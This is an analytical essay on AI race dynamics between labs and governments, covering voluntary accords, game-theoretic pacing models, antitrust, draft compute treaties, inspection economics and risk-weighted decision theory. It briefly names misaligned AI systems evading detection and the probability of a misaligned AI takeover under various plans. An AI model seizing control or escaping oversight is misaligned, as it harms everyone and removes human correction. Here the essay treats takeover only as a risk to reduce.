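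The Accord is more specific, but it doesn't require companies to publish the results of their audits, so outsiders may not find out whether a company has failed one. Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". Amodei signed it for Anthropic and told reporters it was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law later.

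The Paris Call includes governments, but according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Shared alerts could still help if they gave other labs time to check their systems for the reported fault.

We can estimate the most that audits like the Accord's could achieve by assuming they lead every lab to spend much more on safety. In Gan's race model, a 10% safety share at every lab would lower a 75% risk to 67.5%. The 25% share discussed earlier would lower it only to 53.6%, because the labs respond by racing faster. If the labs kept research at 50%, the risk would fall to about 46% by the same equations, so faster racing cancels about a quarter of the benefit. If a common rule also set the labs' speed, the 25% safety share would lower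 the risk to 4.1%.

Even the 21-point reduction is a generous estimate for the Accord, which doesn't require any particular level of safety spending. But the model leaves out the direct benefits of better monitoring. An auditor who catches a misaligned system before a company uses it could lower the risk without any increase in the safety budget.

In this model, a lab acting for itself accepts a month of delay only if the delay cuts risk by much more than the labs would require if they decided together. If the labs voluntarily promised to go slower, each would therefore speed up again as soon as it could choose freely.

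Gan finds one way to slow the labs without a speed limit. If every lab published all its capability research immediately, none could get ahead of the others, and each would slow to the speed of the common rule, at which the risk is 6%. Real labs would probably publish late and keep their best ideas private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published. But the result suggests that an agreement on openness can affect speed, so such an agreement is more relevant here than another promise to test models carefully.

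### When two rivals will hold back without a treaty

Each lab in Gan's race model picks one speed and keeps it, so the labs can't punish a rival that breaks its word. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two profit-seeking firms that can, because each sees how far the other has got and can change its own speed at any moment. The safety threshold described earlier rises at a fixed rate, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits.

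In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability increases. They express the danger of racing as an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would hurt the firms as much as racing from the safety threshold does. The outcome depends on the size of the effective hazard.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
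- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

In their numerical example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. If both firms keep pace with the safety threshold, each receives a value of 0.40, compared with about 0.345 if both race. But a firm that slows down for a while when its rival always races receives only about 0.340. Each firm will therefore race if it expects the other to, even though both would do 16% better by pacing. An agreement could work without fines or inspectors if it convinced each firm that the other would slow down and that breaking the agreement would restart the race.

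This result supports the hope that labs can restrain themselves, but mostly if they think the danger is large. Firms that see little danger or care mainly about the next few years will race. Because firms in the model weigh only their own lost profits, they may also race when the danger to everyone else is much too high. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms then give up less growth to stay within the threshold.

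Firms have more reason to cheat when they can hide their capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers firms that develop a model internally and reveal it only after a fixed lag, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever the firms exceed the threshold, pacing is worth 0.40, while cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately and up to 0.417 if the lag is very long. Firms stop pacing once the lag exceeds about 0.6 in the paper's units of time, because cheating is then worth more.

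Independent evaluators working inside the labs, such as those from the nonprofit METR, could shorten this lag by telling rivals about a lab's capabilities before release. The Accord's audits would do the same only if companies shared the results. When the danger is high enough, though, pacing is stable at any lag, because a firm doesn't want to race even if rivals wouldn't notice.

### Antitrust limits on agreements between labs

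Labs that want to slow down together also have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A promise to delay better products could look like an attempt to protect profits. Gan notes that even the Accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

American antitrust law leaves labs some room to cooperate. Justice Department guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint research and standard-setting, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition instead of treating the arrangement as automatically illegal. Gan suggests distinguishing safety standards and limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A slowdown could give customers more computing power now and worse models later, so its effect on them is unclear.

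Federal officials have shown limited support for less competition among frontier labs. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reports that the Justice Department's acting antitrust head wanted American leadership in AI without unlawful collaboration. But in Gan's race model, adding labs speeds up the race and raises the risk. Baasch could still be right that competition gives customers better and cheaper AI.

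*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes legislation and regulatory guidance to make cooperation on safety easier. A limit imposed by Congress would largely avoid the problem, because companies that obey a law aren't making a private agreement. This gives labs that want a common limit one practical reason to ask the government for it, but also a convenient excuse to do nothing until the government acts.

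### Two designs for a binding agreement

The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation, not a prediction. A November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, is stricter than Plan A. Both depend on the United States and China.

| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | The United States and China | The United States and China first, then nearly every other country |
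| What it limits | Development slows from 2029, stops at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restarts in 2040 | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| How members check | They declare their computing power, count chips, audit data centres and make research public | They locate and monitor chips, inspect data centres, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers |
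| How long it lasts | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 | Until developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly decades |

The draft treaty would ban AI training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would ban new training runs of that size. People could keep using existing models.

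Members would also have to put any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 running at half speed would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations but only two weeks to reach 10^22. The rule would make it hard to train a banned model on a small hidden cluster, but someone could still do a smaller run without the required approval.

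Better algorithms would make those small runs more dangerous, because a developer could train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some research as well as chips. Research is harder to monitor than a large data centre, because a few people can develop an idea on paper without using much power or specialized equipment. The draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect restricted research. To stop it, the draft provides for sanctions, export controls and, if necessary, disruption of illegal projects.

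Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, ending the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information and imposing costs on industry. It could also give governments powers that authoritarian leaders might abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable and expect alignment to remain unsolved if the race continues. A reader who thinks the risk is far lower, or that a pause of a year or two would be enough to solve alignment, has much less reason to accept the drawbacks.

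The treaty also needs support that doesn't exist yet, as its drafters acknowledge. They describe a version that countries could adopt in stages. The early stages would be useful even if the full treaty never followed, because a government must know where the chips are before it can enforce any of these limits.

Plan A lets AI become much more capable before development stops, and critics disagree about whether it restricts the right things. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers who can freely share ideas will probably discover an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, and inspecting data centres wouldn't prevent that. The commenter would restrict the publication of advanced AI research, as governments have done with some military research, and would prefer to ban creating new models altogether.

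One reply was that Plan A already includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress. One of the scenario's authors was open to stricter rules if governments would support them, but warned that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and check companies' safety claims. Another commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, so small groups would be unlikely to make the crucial discovery. Controlling data centres would then also slow most research, but if the commenter is wrong, Plan A could fail even with perfect inspections.

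If the American and Chinese governments kept a very efficient algorithm secret from everyone else, each could run it in a small hidden facility without the other noticing. The agreement would then last only if both governments were frightened enough of the technology to leave it alone. The commenter who proposed secrecy conceded that this would still be very bad news, and valued secrecy mainly because it might delay the discovery.

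### How long a pause can last

Even an agreement that works well at first can become harder to enforce. Gan assumes that both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, so that their computing power doubles every six months. The visible gap between them stays the same, but the later a secret project starts, the faster it can close that gap.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag, because copying gets slower as the gap narrows. If copying closes a share δ of the gap each month and the follower's own research adds a constant amount, the catch-up time is

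T = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where u is the ratio of progress from copying to progress from the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. Growing computing power speeds up the follower's own research, and the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. The other country has to detect a secret project and respond within that time.

Each country also has to judge that it gains more from the agreement than it gives up. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 units of value if both comply, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it alone advances undetected, and 0.6 if only its rival does. Inspectors find secret projects at a steady average rate. If they find one in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0.

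Cheating is then unattractive if the chance of being caught, q, satisfies

(1 − q) × 3.2 + q × 1.0 ≤ 2.5,

which gives a minimum of about 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of finding a project in time. A rate of one discovery a month would cost each country 27 units, with lower rates costing proportionally less. Since cooperation is worth only 1.5 units more than racing, neither country will pay for a rate above 0.056.

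| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries per month needed to deter cheating | Value of cooperating after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After about 19 months, the drawbacks of inspections strict enough to deter cheating outweigh the benefits of cooperation. By then, the time the follower needs to catch up has fallen to 6.9 months. By comparison, Plan A's pause is meant to last five years.

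The date depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to almost 32 months, close to the end of the 36-month pause that Gan considers, while doubling it prevents any agreement. A two-month delay in responding to cheating cuts the limit to 11 months. If both countries also commit to equally good safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts about 25 months.

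A follower would catch up faster if it had as much computing power as the leader and made all its progress through its own research. If it were still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months, and the countries couldn't sustain an agreement at the original inspection cost, although they could at half that cost. If China becomes less dependent on American technology, a treaty will therefore need better inspections, even if China gets no closer to the frontier.

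The 19 months shouldn't guide a real negotiation, because Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the inspection cost for illustration. The example also uses milder risks than the takeoff model. With that model's 80% risk from a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race after catching its rival cheating, so its threat to restart isn't believable at first. Safety research during the pause lowers the risk, and the agreement becomes workable from about month 6 to month 10. If the starting risk is 25%, the threat is believable immediately, but cooperation is worth less and the agreement is workable for only a few days. Halving the inspection cost extends that to about five months.

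Deterring a rational government is also much easier than catching every cheat. With a 32% chance of detection, 68% of attempts would succeed. To catch nine in ten at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 units on inspections, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. A government that misjudged the odds, or valued supremacy more than Gan assumes, might therefore try to break out and succeed. Gan counts a breakout as successful if the follower overtakes the paused leader, even though in the example the leader would restart on schedule and still finish the takeoff first. If a temporary lead is less valuable than Gan assumes, the agreement could last longer.

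### If the agreement collapses

Chips that accumulate during a pause also make AI progress faster once it ends. Computing power that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in two years and 64-fold in three. By Gan's equations, a takeoff that would take 18 months without a pause would take about 11 months if labs returned to full speed after a one-year pause, 6.5 months after a two-year pause and less than four months after a three-year pause.

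How dangerous this is depends on what researchers learned during the pause. If labs did no useful safety work for three years and then raced, the risk would rise from 75% to more than 90%, because they would build the most dangerous systems before learning how to control them. With intensive safety research, the same pause leads to the 2.3% risk in the first table. An agreement that prevents new models but gives researchers no money, computing power or access to existing models could therefore do more harm than good if it later collapses.

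Limiting the supply of chips would slow both cheating and a sudden restart. In Gan's model, if computing power stopped growing during the pause, the follower would need at least 12 months to catch up no matter when it started, and the time available to respond wouldn't shrink. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a participant proposed a version of Plan A that lets work on algorithms continue but heavily restricts computing power, and guessed that in many cases this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. One of the scenario's authors counted it among about five plans that could compete with the published one. This version would deprive customers of computing power that the published plan would let them use, and would leave the world more exposed if someone discovered an algorithm that needs very few chips.

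## At what scale the effect stops being small

The table below shows how much donors, labs, states and coalitions can each reduce the probability of AI catastrophe, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), for three starting levels of risk.

| Actor and action | Starting from 75% | From 25% | From 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A donor gives $1 million | 0.001–0.008 | 0.001–0.008 | 0.001–0.008 |
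| A foundation gives $1 billion | 1–8 | 1–8 | 1–8 |
| One of three labs almost stops, and rivals don't react | 1,400 | 650 | At most 160 |
| The US delays the end of takeoff by 12 months | 2,800 | 1,300 | 270 |
| The US and China both pause for 24 months | 6,900 | 2,400 | 480 |

The donation rows use prices of $120 million and $1 billion per basis point in every column, but only because nobody has published separate prices for different levels of risk. Donors probably achieve less when there is less risk to remove. The other rows come from Gan's equations, whose main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. In the last row, the starting figure is the total risk from both countries' labs.

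Even at a starting risk of 5%, the lab's effect is up to 20,000 times that of the million-dollar donor and 20 times that of the foundation. All the effects are smaller for people who think the risk is much lower. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If the sceptics are right, the whole world can remove only 12 basis points of risk, and a lab responsible for a third of the danger can remove about four, which would still save more than three million lives in expectation.

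The argument that the effect is small relies on a low estimate, but it also assumes that each basis point of risk takes the same resources to shift, that nobody else reacts, that independent bets average out, and that value is nearly linear in what is at stake. These assumptions fail at different scales.

### A constant price

Suppose the benefit of AI safety funding grows with the logarithm of total spending, as the earlier career model assumed for the number of researchers. A donor who increases the field's spending by a fraction y then pays an average price per unit of benefit of y / ln(1 + y) times the starting price. Treating the price as constant overstates the benefit by 0.5% for a donor who adds 1% to the field's spending, by 5% for one who adds 10%, and by 44% for one who doubles it.

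The main funders expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. A gift of $1 million is 0.06% of that, small enough for its donor to ignore the curve. Coefficient Giving's commitments of over $1 billion are more than half of the total, so it has to take the curve into account. If it withdrew $1 billion, the loss on this curve would be 46% larger than an estimate based on the current price.

Adding up the small effects of labs and states understates their combined effect, especially when the total risk is high. If the total risk is 75%, removing a little cumulative hazard lowers the probability of catastrophe by a quarter of the hazard removed. If three labs each contribute a third of the hazard, applying that rate to one lab's whole share gives a reduction of 11.6 percentage points instead of 14.7, and applying it to all three gives 35 points instead of 75. If the total risk is 5%, the same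 shortcut is wrong by less than 1% for one lab and less than 3% for all three. People who expect a low risk can therefore add up labs' effects with little error.

### Whether rivals would take a lab's place

Lab leaders commonly defend staying in the race by arguing that rivals would replace them, so their effect is small however large it appears. That argument works only if the replacement would be nearly complete.

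In Gan's model, rivals' reactions don't cancel the whole benefit of one lab stopping. If one of the three labs almost stops and both rivals race as fast as the model allows, with 95% of their computing power in capability research, the total risk is about 68%, down from 75%. If the lab instead closes and its rivals divide its chips between them, each rival can do as much capability research as if it had raised that research's share of its computing power from 50% to 75%. The risk is then about 65%, compared with 60% if the rivals had gained nothing, so the extra chips cancel about a third of the benefit.

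These results assume that each lab's system adds its own danger. The danger might instead come from the race as a whole, so that two labs at full speed are as dangerous as three. Closing one lab would then help only if the others slowed down. They do slow down in Gan's model, where the risk with two labs is 53%. But the model leaves out new entrants, and a company just behind the frontier could take the closed lab's place.

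Nobody knows how complete the replacement would be, so a lab has to average over the possibilities. Suppose rivals will either replace it completely or not react at all. For the lab's expected effect to fall to ten basis points, roughly what a billion-dollar foundation achieves, its leaders would have to be 99.3% sure of complete replacement if the starting risk is 75%, 98.5% sure if it is 25%, and 94% sure if it is 5%. Evidence about competitors' behaviour seems unlikely to justify that much confidence.

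The case for racing is also weaker if a rival would build the same system anyway. The rival's system would bring the same medicines and economic growth, so the lab's participation would add as little good as harm. The lab's leaders can claim to be irreplaceable because they are more careful than their rivals, but only if they accept that their own choices make a large difference.

Other actors' reactions can also reverse an effect without making it small. In Gan's two-country model, the monthly risk cap raises the risk of catastrophe by 17 points when the follower races.

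### Bets that average out

If many altruists take separate gambles, the winners can make up for the losers. How well this works depends on how evenly they divide the total stake. Suppose each actor i stakes a share sᵢ of the total, and the bets are independent and equally risky. The spread of the combined result, relative to that of a single bet on everything, is

√(s₁² + s₂² + ...),

and the effective number of bets is 1/Σs². With 10,000 equal donors, the relative spread is 1/√10,000, or 1%. The group can therefore expect almost exactly the average result, and each member can reasonably be risk-neutral for the group's sake. With three equal labs, the relative spread is 58%.

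Large funders make philanthropy less diversified than the number of donors suggests. If one funder provides $1 billion of a field's $1.8 billion, the effective number of bets is at most 3.2, however many people give the rest, which is only slightly better than three labs. The funder's many grants can fail separately, but if they all depend on the same view of how AI will develop, they can also fail together.

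Shared mistakes matter even more for large groups. If every pair of n equal bets has a correlation of ρ, the relative spread is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Ten thousand donors with a correlation of only 0.1 have a relative spread of 32%, the same as about ten independent donors. Adding another million would barely reduce the spread. Three labs with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to one and a half independent labs.

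Gains and losses across many actors don't average out when one of the possible losses is extinction, because it would wipe out everybody's gains. If 1,000 actors each take an independent 0.1% risk of causing extinction, the total risk is 63%, even though each actor's own risk is small.

Correlation lowers the total risk. If all 1,000 risks depended on the same fact, so that either everyone's system was fatal or nobody's was, the total would be only 0.1%. Three labs that would each have a 37% chance of causing a catastrophe alone have a combined 75% chance if their risks are independent, but only 37% if either all of them would cause one or none would. Spreading a dangerous project across many independent developers therefore increases the risk, even though the same kind of diversification makes a portfolio of charities safer.

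### How much is at stake

The last assumption is that value is nearly a straight line over the range an actor can affect. A double-or-nothing bet is a simple test. Suppose someone stakes a share f of everything of value. If they win, the total grows by f, and if they lose, it shrinks by f. Under logarithmic value, where every doubling is worth the same amount, the bet is worth taking only if the chance of winning is at least

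−ln(1 − f) / [ln(1 + f) − ln(1 − f)].

The next table compares this with linear value and with square-root value, which lies between the two.

| Share of everything at stake | Linear value | Square-root value | Logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50.13% | 50.25% |
| 10% | 50% | 51.3% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 56.6% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% | 70.7% | No chance below 100% is enough |

For small bets under logarithmic value, the required chance of winning is about 50% plus a quarter of the share at stake. Someone who stakes less than 4% of all the good in the world, as every donor does, therefore needs less than one percentage point above 50%, which is far smaller than the error in any estimate of their odds.

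A donor can still be large within one cause. If the benefit of AI safety spending is logarithmic, a funder needs a 65% chance of winning to justify a double-or-nothing bet with $1 billion of the field's $1.8 billion, compared with 50.014% for a $1 million bet. So the largest foundations are too big to be risk-neutral about their field's budget, even though they are tiny relative to the world economy.

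A lab or state that risks extinction is in the table's bottom row. Logarithmic value is hard to accept there because it treats extinction as infinitely bad. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would be unacceptable in exchange for doubling the value of the whole future. For the same gain, a risk of up to 29% would be acceptable under square-root value and up to 50% under linear value. If the future would be only 10% better, the limits are 4.7% and 9.1%. Someone deciding whether to launch a system could therefore accept about twice as much risk under linear value as under square-root value.

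### A small chance of an immense difference

A donor who lowers the risk of extinction by one microprobability (one in a million) is still paying for the whole difference between extinction and survival. The change in probability is small but the stake is not, so it doesn't follow that donors can use a straight line and labs can't.

In the standard theory of rational choice, expected utility theory, an option's worth is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability. This means that probability counts in a straight line at every scale, whatever the shape of the value curve. Let δ be the change in probability, and let the future be worth W. Preventing extinction with probability δ is worth

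δ × [u(W) − u(0)],

where u is the valuation. An equal chance of doubling the future's value is worth

δ × [u(2W) − u(W)].

If value is linear, a small chance δ of saving the future is worth as much as the same chance of doubling it. With square-root value, it is worth 1 / (√2 − 1), or about 2.4, times as much. Both values are proportional to δ, so their ratio stays the same however small δ is.

Suppose a donor can either lower the risk of extinction by one microprobability or raise the chance of a future twice as good by two microprobabilities. The second grant is worth twice as much as the first if value is linear, but only 0.83 times as much if value follows a square root. The disagreement between these views of value is just as large at this scale, so the donor can't ignore it just because they are a small actor.

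The shape of the curve makes no difference if every option affects only the probability of survival. A grant that is certain to remove one microprobability of extinction is as good as one with a 10% chance of removing ten. The same holds for labs and governments. A lab choosing between two safety measures that would leave the surviving world equally good should pick the one with the larger expected reduction in risk, however uncertain that reduction is. An actor's size matters when it divides a budget with diminishing returns, but for extinction it matters more whether the options also differ in how good the surviving world would be.

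### If value is linear

Some people reject curved valuations of the world. A happy life seems equally worth having whether there are a billion other happy people or a trillion, especially if those people live far away and never meet. If so, the second trillion lives are as good as the first, and scale never gives an altruist a reason to be cautious.

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives a simple version of the linear case in order to challenge it. The model has four possible futures and counts the total human happiness in each.

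| Future | Value in extremely happy years of life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donation lowers the chance of extinction by ten in a million and raises the chances of the other three futures in proportion. Its expected benefit is about a billion extremely happy years of life. Saving a hundred young children would add only about 7,000 less happy years. Almost all of the donation's expected benefit comes from the long happy future, which is very improbable but enormously valuable.

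The usual objection is that treating value as linear justifies reckless gambles. Someone who accepts a 51% chance of doubling the future's value and a 49% chance of destroying it should accept the bet again after winning. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by 22%, but the chance that anything survives is about one in 840. People who hold the linear view have to accept this result or find a reason why nobody would face such a bet.

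In the choices that labs and governments face, though, linear value can justify great caution. If the future could last a billion years at a steady level, a year's delay loses about a billionth of its value, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than a thousandth of a microprobability. Someone who counts only people now alive would require a far larger reduction. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the population, and advanced AI might have saved some of them. If it would have saved all of them, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points. Both people value outcomes linearly but disagree about whose lives count.

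### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Other philosophers question the rule that outcomes should be weighted in proportion to their probability. The best-developed alternative is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory. It starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by R(p). Here p is the probability of doing at least as well as the better outcome, and the function R describes a person's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use R(p) = p^1.5, which makes an even chance of 100 units or nothing worth about 35 units for certain. In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, Buchak considers what such attitudes imply for choosing between causes.

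When Pettigrew applies this theory to the four futures, the ranking of donations reverses. Someone with that moderate level of caution should rank a charity that brings about a peaceful end to humanity first, doing nothing second, and preventing extinction last. The donation that prevents extinction slightly raises the chance of the long miserable future, and a cautious person gives this worst case more weight than the much likelier happy one. In the model, the exponent in R only has to exceed about 1.41 for the ranking to change.

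Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the theory or the assumptions about value, and Pettigrew takes no position on which conclusion to draw. The result depends on the model including a future as bad as the best one is good. Without that future, the same cautious person should pay to prevent extinction.

Being a small actor doesn't change the ranking either. If one donor changes the probabilities a thousand times less than another, the benefits and drawbacks shrink in proportion. For some comparisons, the theory departs further from ordinary expected value as the probability gets smaller. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5% and nothing else could double the future's value. With the exponent of 1.5, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth about 15 times as much as a 1% chance of doubling the future's value. Reducing it by 0.0001 percentage points is worth nearly 1,500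 times as much as a 0.0001% chance of doubling that value.

The theory also affects what people may risk on others' behalf. Pettigrew imagines a leader roped to seven other climbers, who must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section without consulting them. Five of the eight would accept the danger and three wouldn't. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a decision that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the most cautious among them. Buchak goes further, arguing that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Pettigrew considers that too strong, because a government can be justified in building nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens would rather not take the risk.

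Even the weaker principle is a problem for a frontier lab, whose decisions expose eight billion people to a danger they haven't agreed to. The lab's leaders couldn't justify a gamble just by saying that they are risk-neutral. Pettigrew limits the principle to choices that could cause harm, so most donors could still gamble on research that might simply fail. But it would apply to a donor whose grant might help start a reckless company.

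### Wanting to make a difference oneself

A donor might also be cautious out of a wish to avoid achieving nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) calls this difference-making risk aversion. In one of its examples, Evie has $1,000 to give. She believes that preventing extinction has the higher expected value, but she gives to global health because money spent on preventing extinction would almost certainly have no effect.

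Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes avoiding the worst states of the world, which might favour preventing extinction, from avoiding a wasted effort. For a small donor worried about AI, these two kinds of caution can lead to opposite choices.

Greaves and colleagues argue that aversion to making no difference isn't true benevolence, because it can favour a worse prospect for the world. In a slightly simplified version of their example, a coin flip determines how good the world will be.

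| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose a coin flip decides whether the world starts with 0 or 10 units of value. Option A adds 10 units either way. Option B adds 21 if the world starts with 0 and nothing if it starts with 10, so someone who fears making no difference may choose A. But A gives the world an even chance of ending with 10 or 20 units, while B gives it an even chance of 10 or 21. Anyone who cares only about how the world turns out should therefore prefer B, whatever their attitude to risk.

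The problem gets worse when several people act. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one of them will succeed. If both choose the risky project, they save four lives for certain. If both choose the safe project because they fear making no difference, they also save four lives but do some harm. Two funders could make this mistake if exactly one of two alignment methods will work and neither wants to risk backing the wrong one.

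Risk-neutral altruists with the same values and factual beliefs don't have to end up this way. They agree on the expected value of each combination of choices. If they have settled on the best combination, none of them can improve the result by changing only their own choice, so the combination is stable. They can still fail by misjudging what the others will do. This is little reassurance about AI labs, which compete for profit and disagree about the danger.

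Defenders of difference-making have tried to repair it. *Better difference-making views* suggests treating gains and losses more symmetrically and no longer treating inaction as a special baseline. It also suggests sorting each option's outcomes before comparing them, so that it doesn't matter which outcome goes with which side of the coin. In the coin example, sorting would compare 10 with 10 and 20 with 21, so B would be the better option. Greaves and colleagues also allow that people may want their own lives to be meaningful, as long as they don't mistake this for wanting the world to be better.

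Whether this kind of caution matters in practice depends on the actor's size. A donor who removes one microprobability has a 99.9999% chance of changing nothing, while a lab that removes 14 percentage points has a 14% chance of preventing a catastrophe. But ten thousand such donors together remove a full percentage point, which would save 80 million lives in expectation. If they all gave to something else to avoid wasting their gifts, that reduction would be lost. Greaves and colleagues note that people who care about the difference they make together avoid the worst of these failures within their group, but it is hard to say why the group should not include everybody.

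### What caution costs

These theories agree more often than their differences suggest. Eli Lifland estimated each plan's chance of leading to a great future and its chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and Hamamoto reports both estimates.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage of China's projects | 50% | 25% |
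| C+: domestic regulation | 45% | 25% |
| C: leading lab slows down | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% |

Plan A has the highest chance of both results and Plan D the lowest. Anyone who prefers a great future to ordinary survival, and ordinary survival to a takeover, should rank Plan A first and Plan D last, whether they use linear value, square-root value or a risk-weighted theory. However, Plan A also raises the chance of surviving without a great future from 15% to 30%. If many of those futures would be worse than a takeover, like Pettigrew's miserable one, a very cautious person could disagree with this ranking. The figures are one forecaster's guesses and start from a 75% risk.

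The theories give different answers when slowing down makes the surviving world worse, for instance because people die while waiting for new medicines. The next table shows how much better the surviving world would have to be without the American 12-month delay for racing to be the better choice, assuming a catastrophe has a value of zero.

| Risk without and with the delay | Linear value | Square-root value |
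|---|---|---|
| 75% and 47% | 112% better | 349% better |
| 25% and 12% | 17% better | 38% better |
| 5% and 2.3% | 3% better | 6% better |

If the starting risk is 75%, hardly anyone could justify racing on either a linear or a square-root valuation, because arriving a year earlier would have to more than double the value of the future. If it is 5%, someone who counts mainly the people alive today might think that arriving a year earlier makes the future 4% better. On that estimate, a government that uses linear value would race, and one that uses square-root value would accept the delay.
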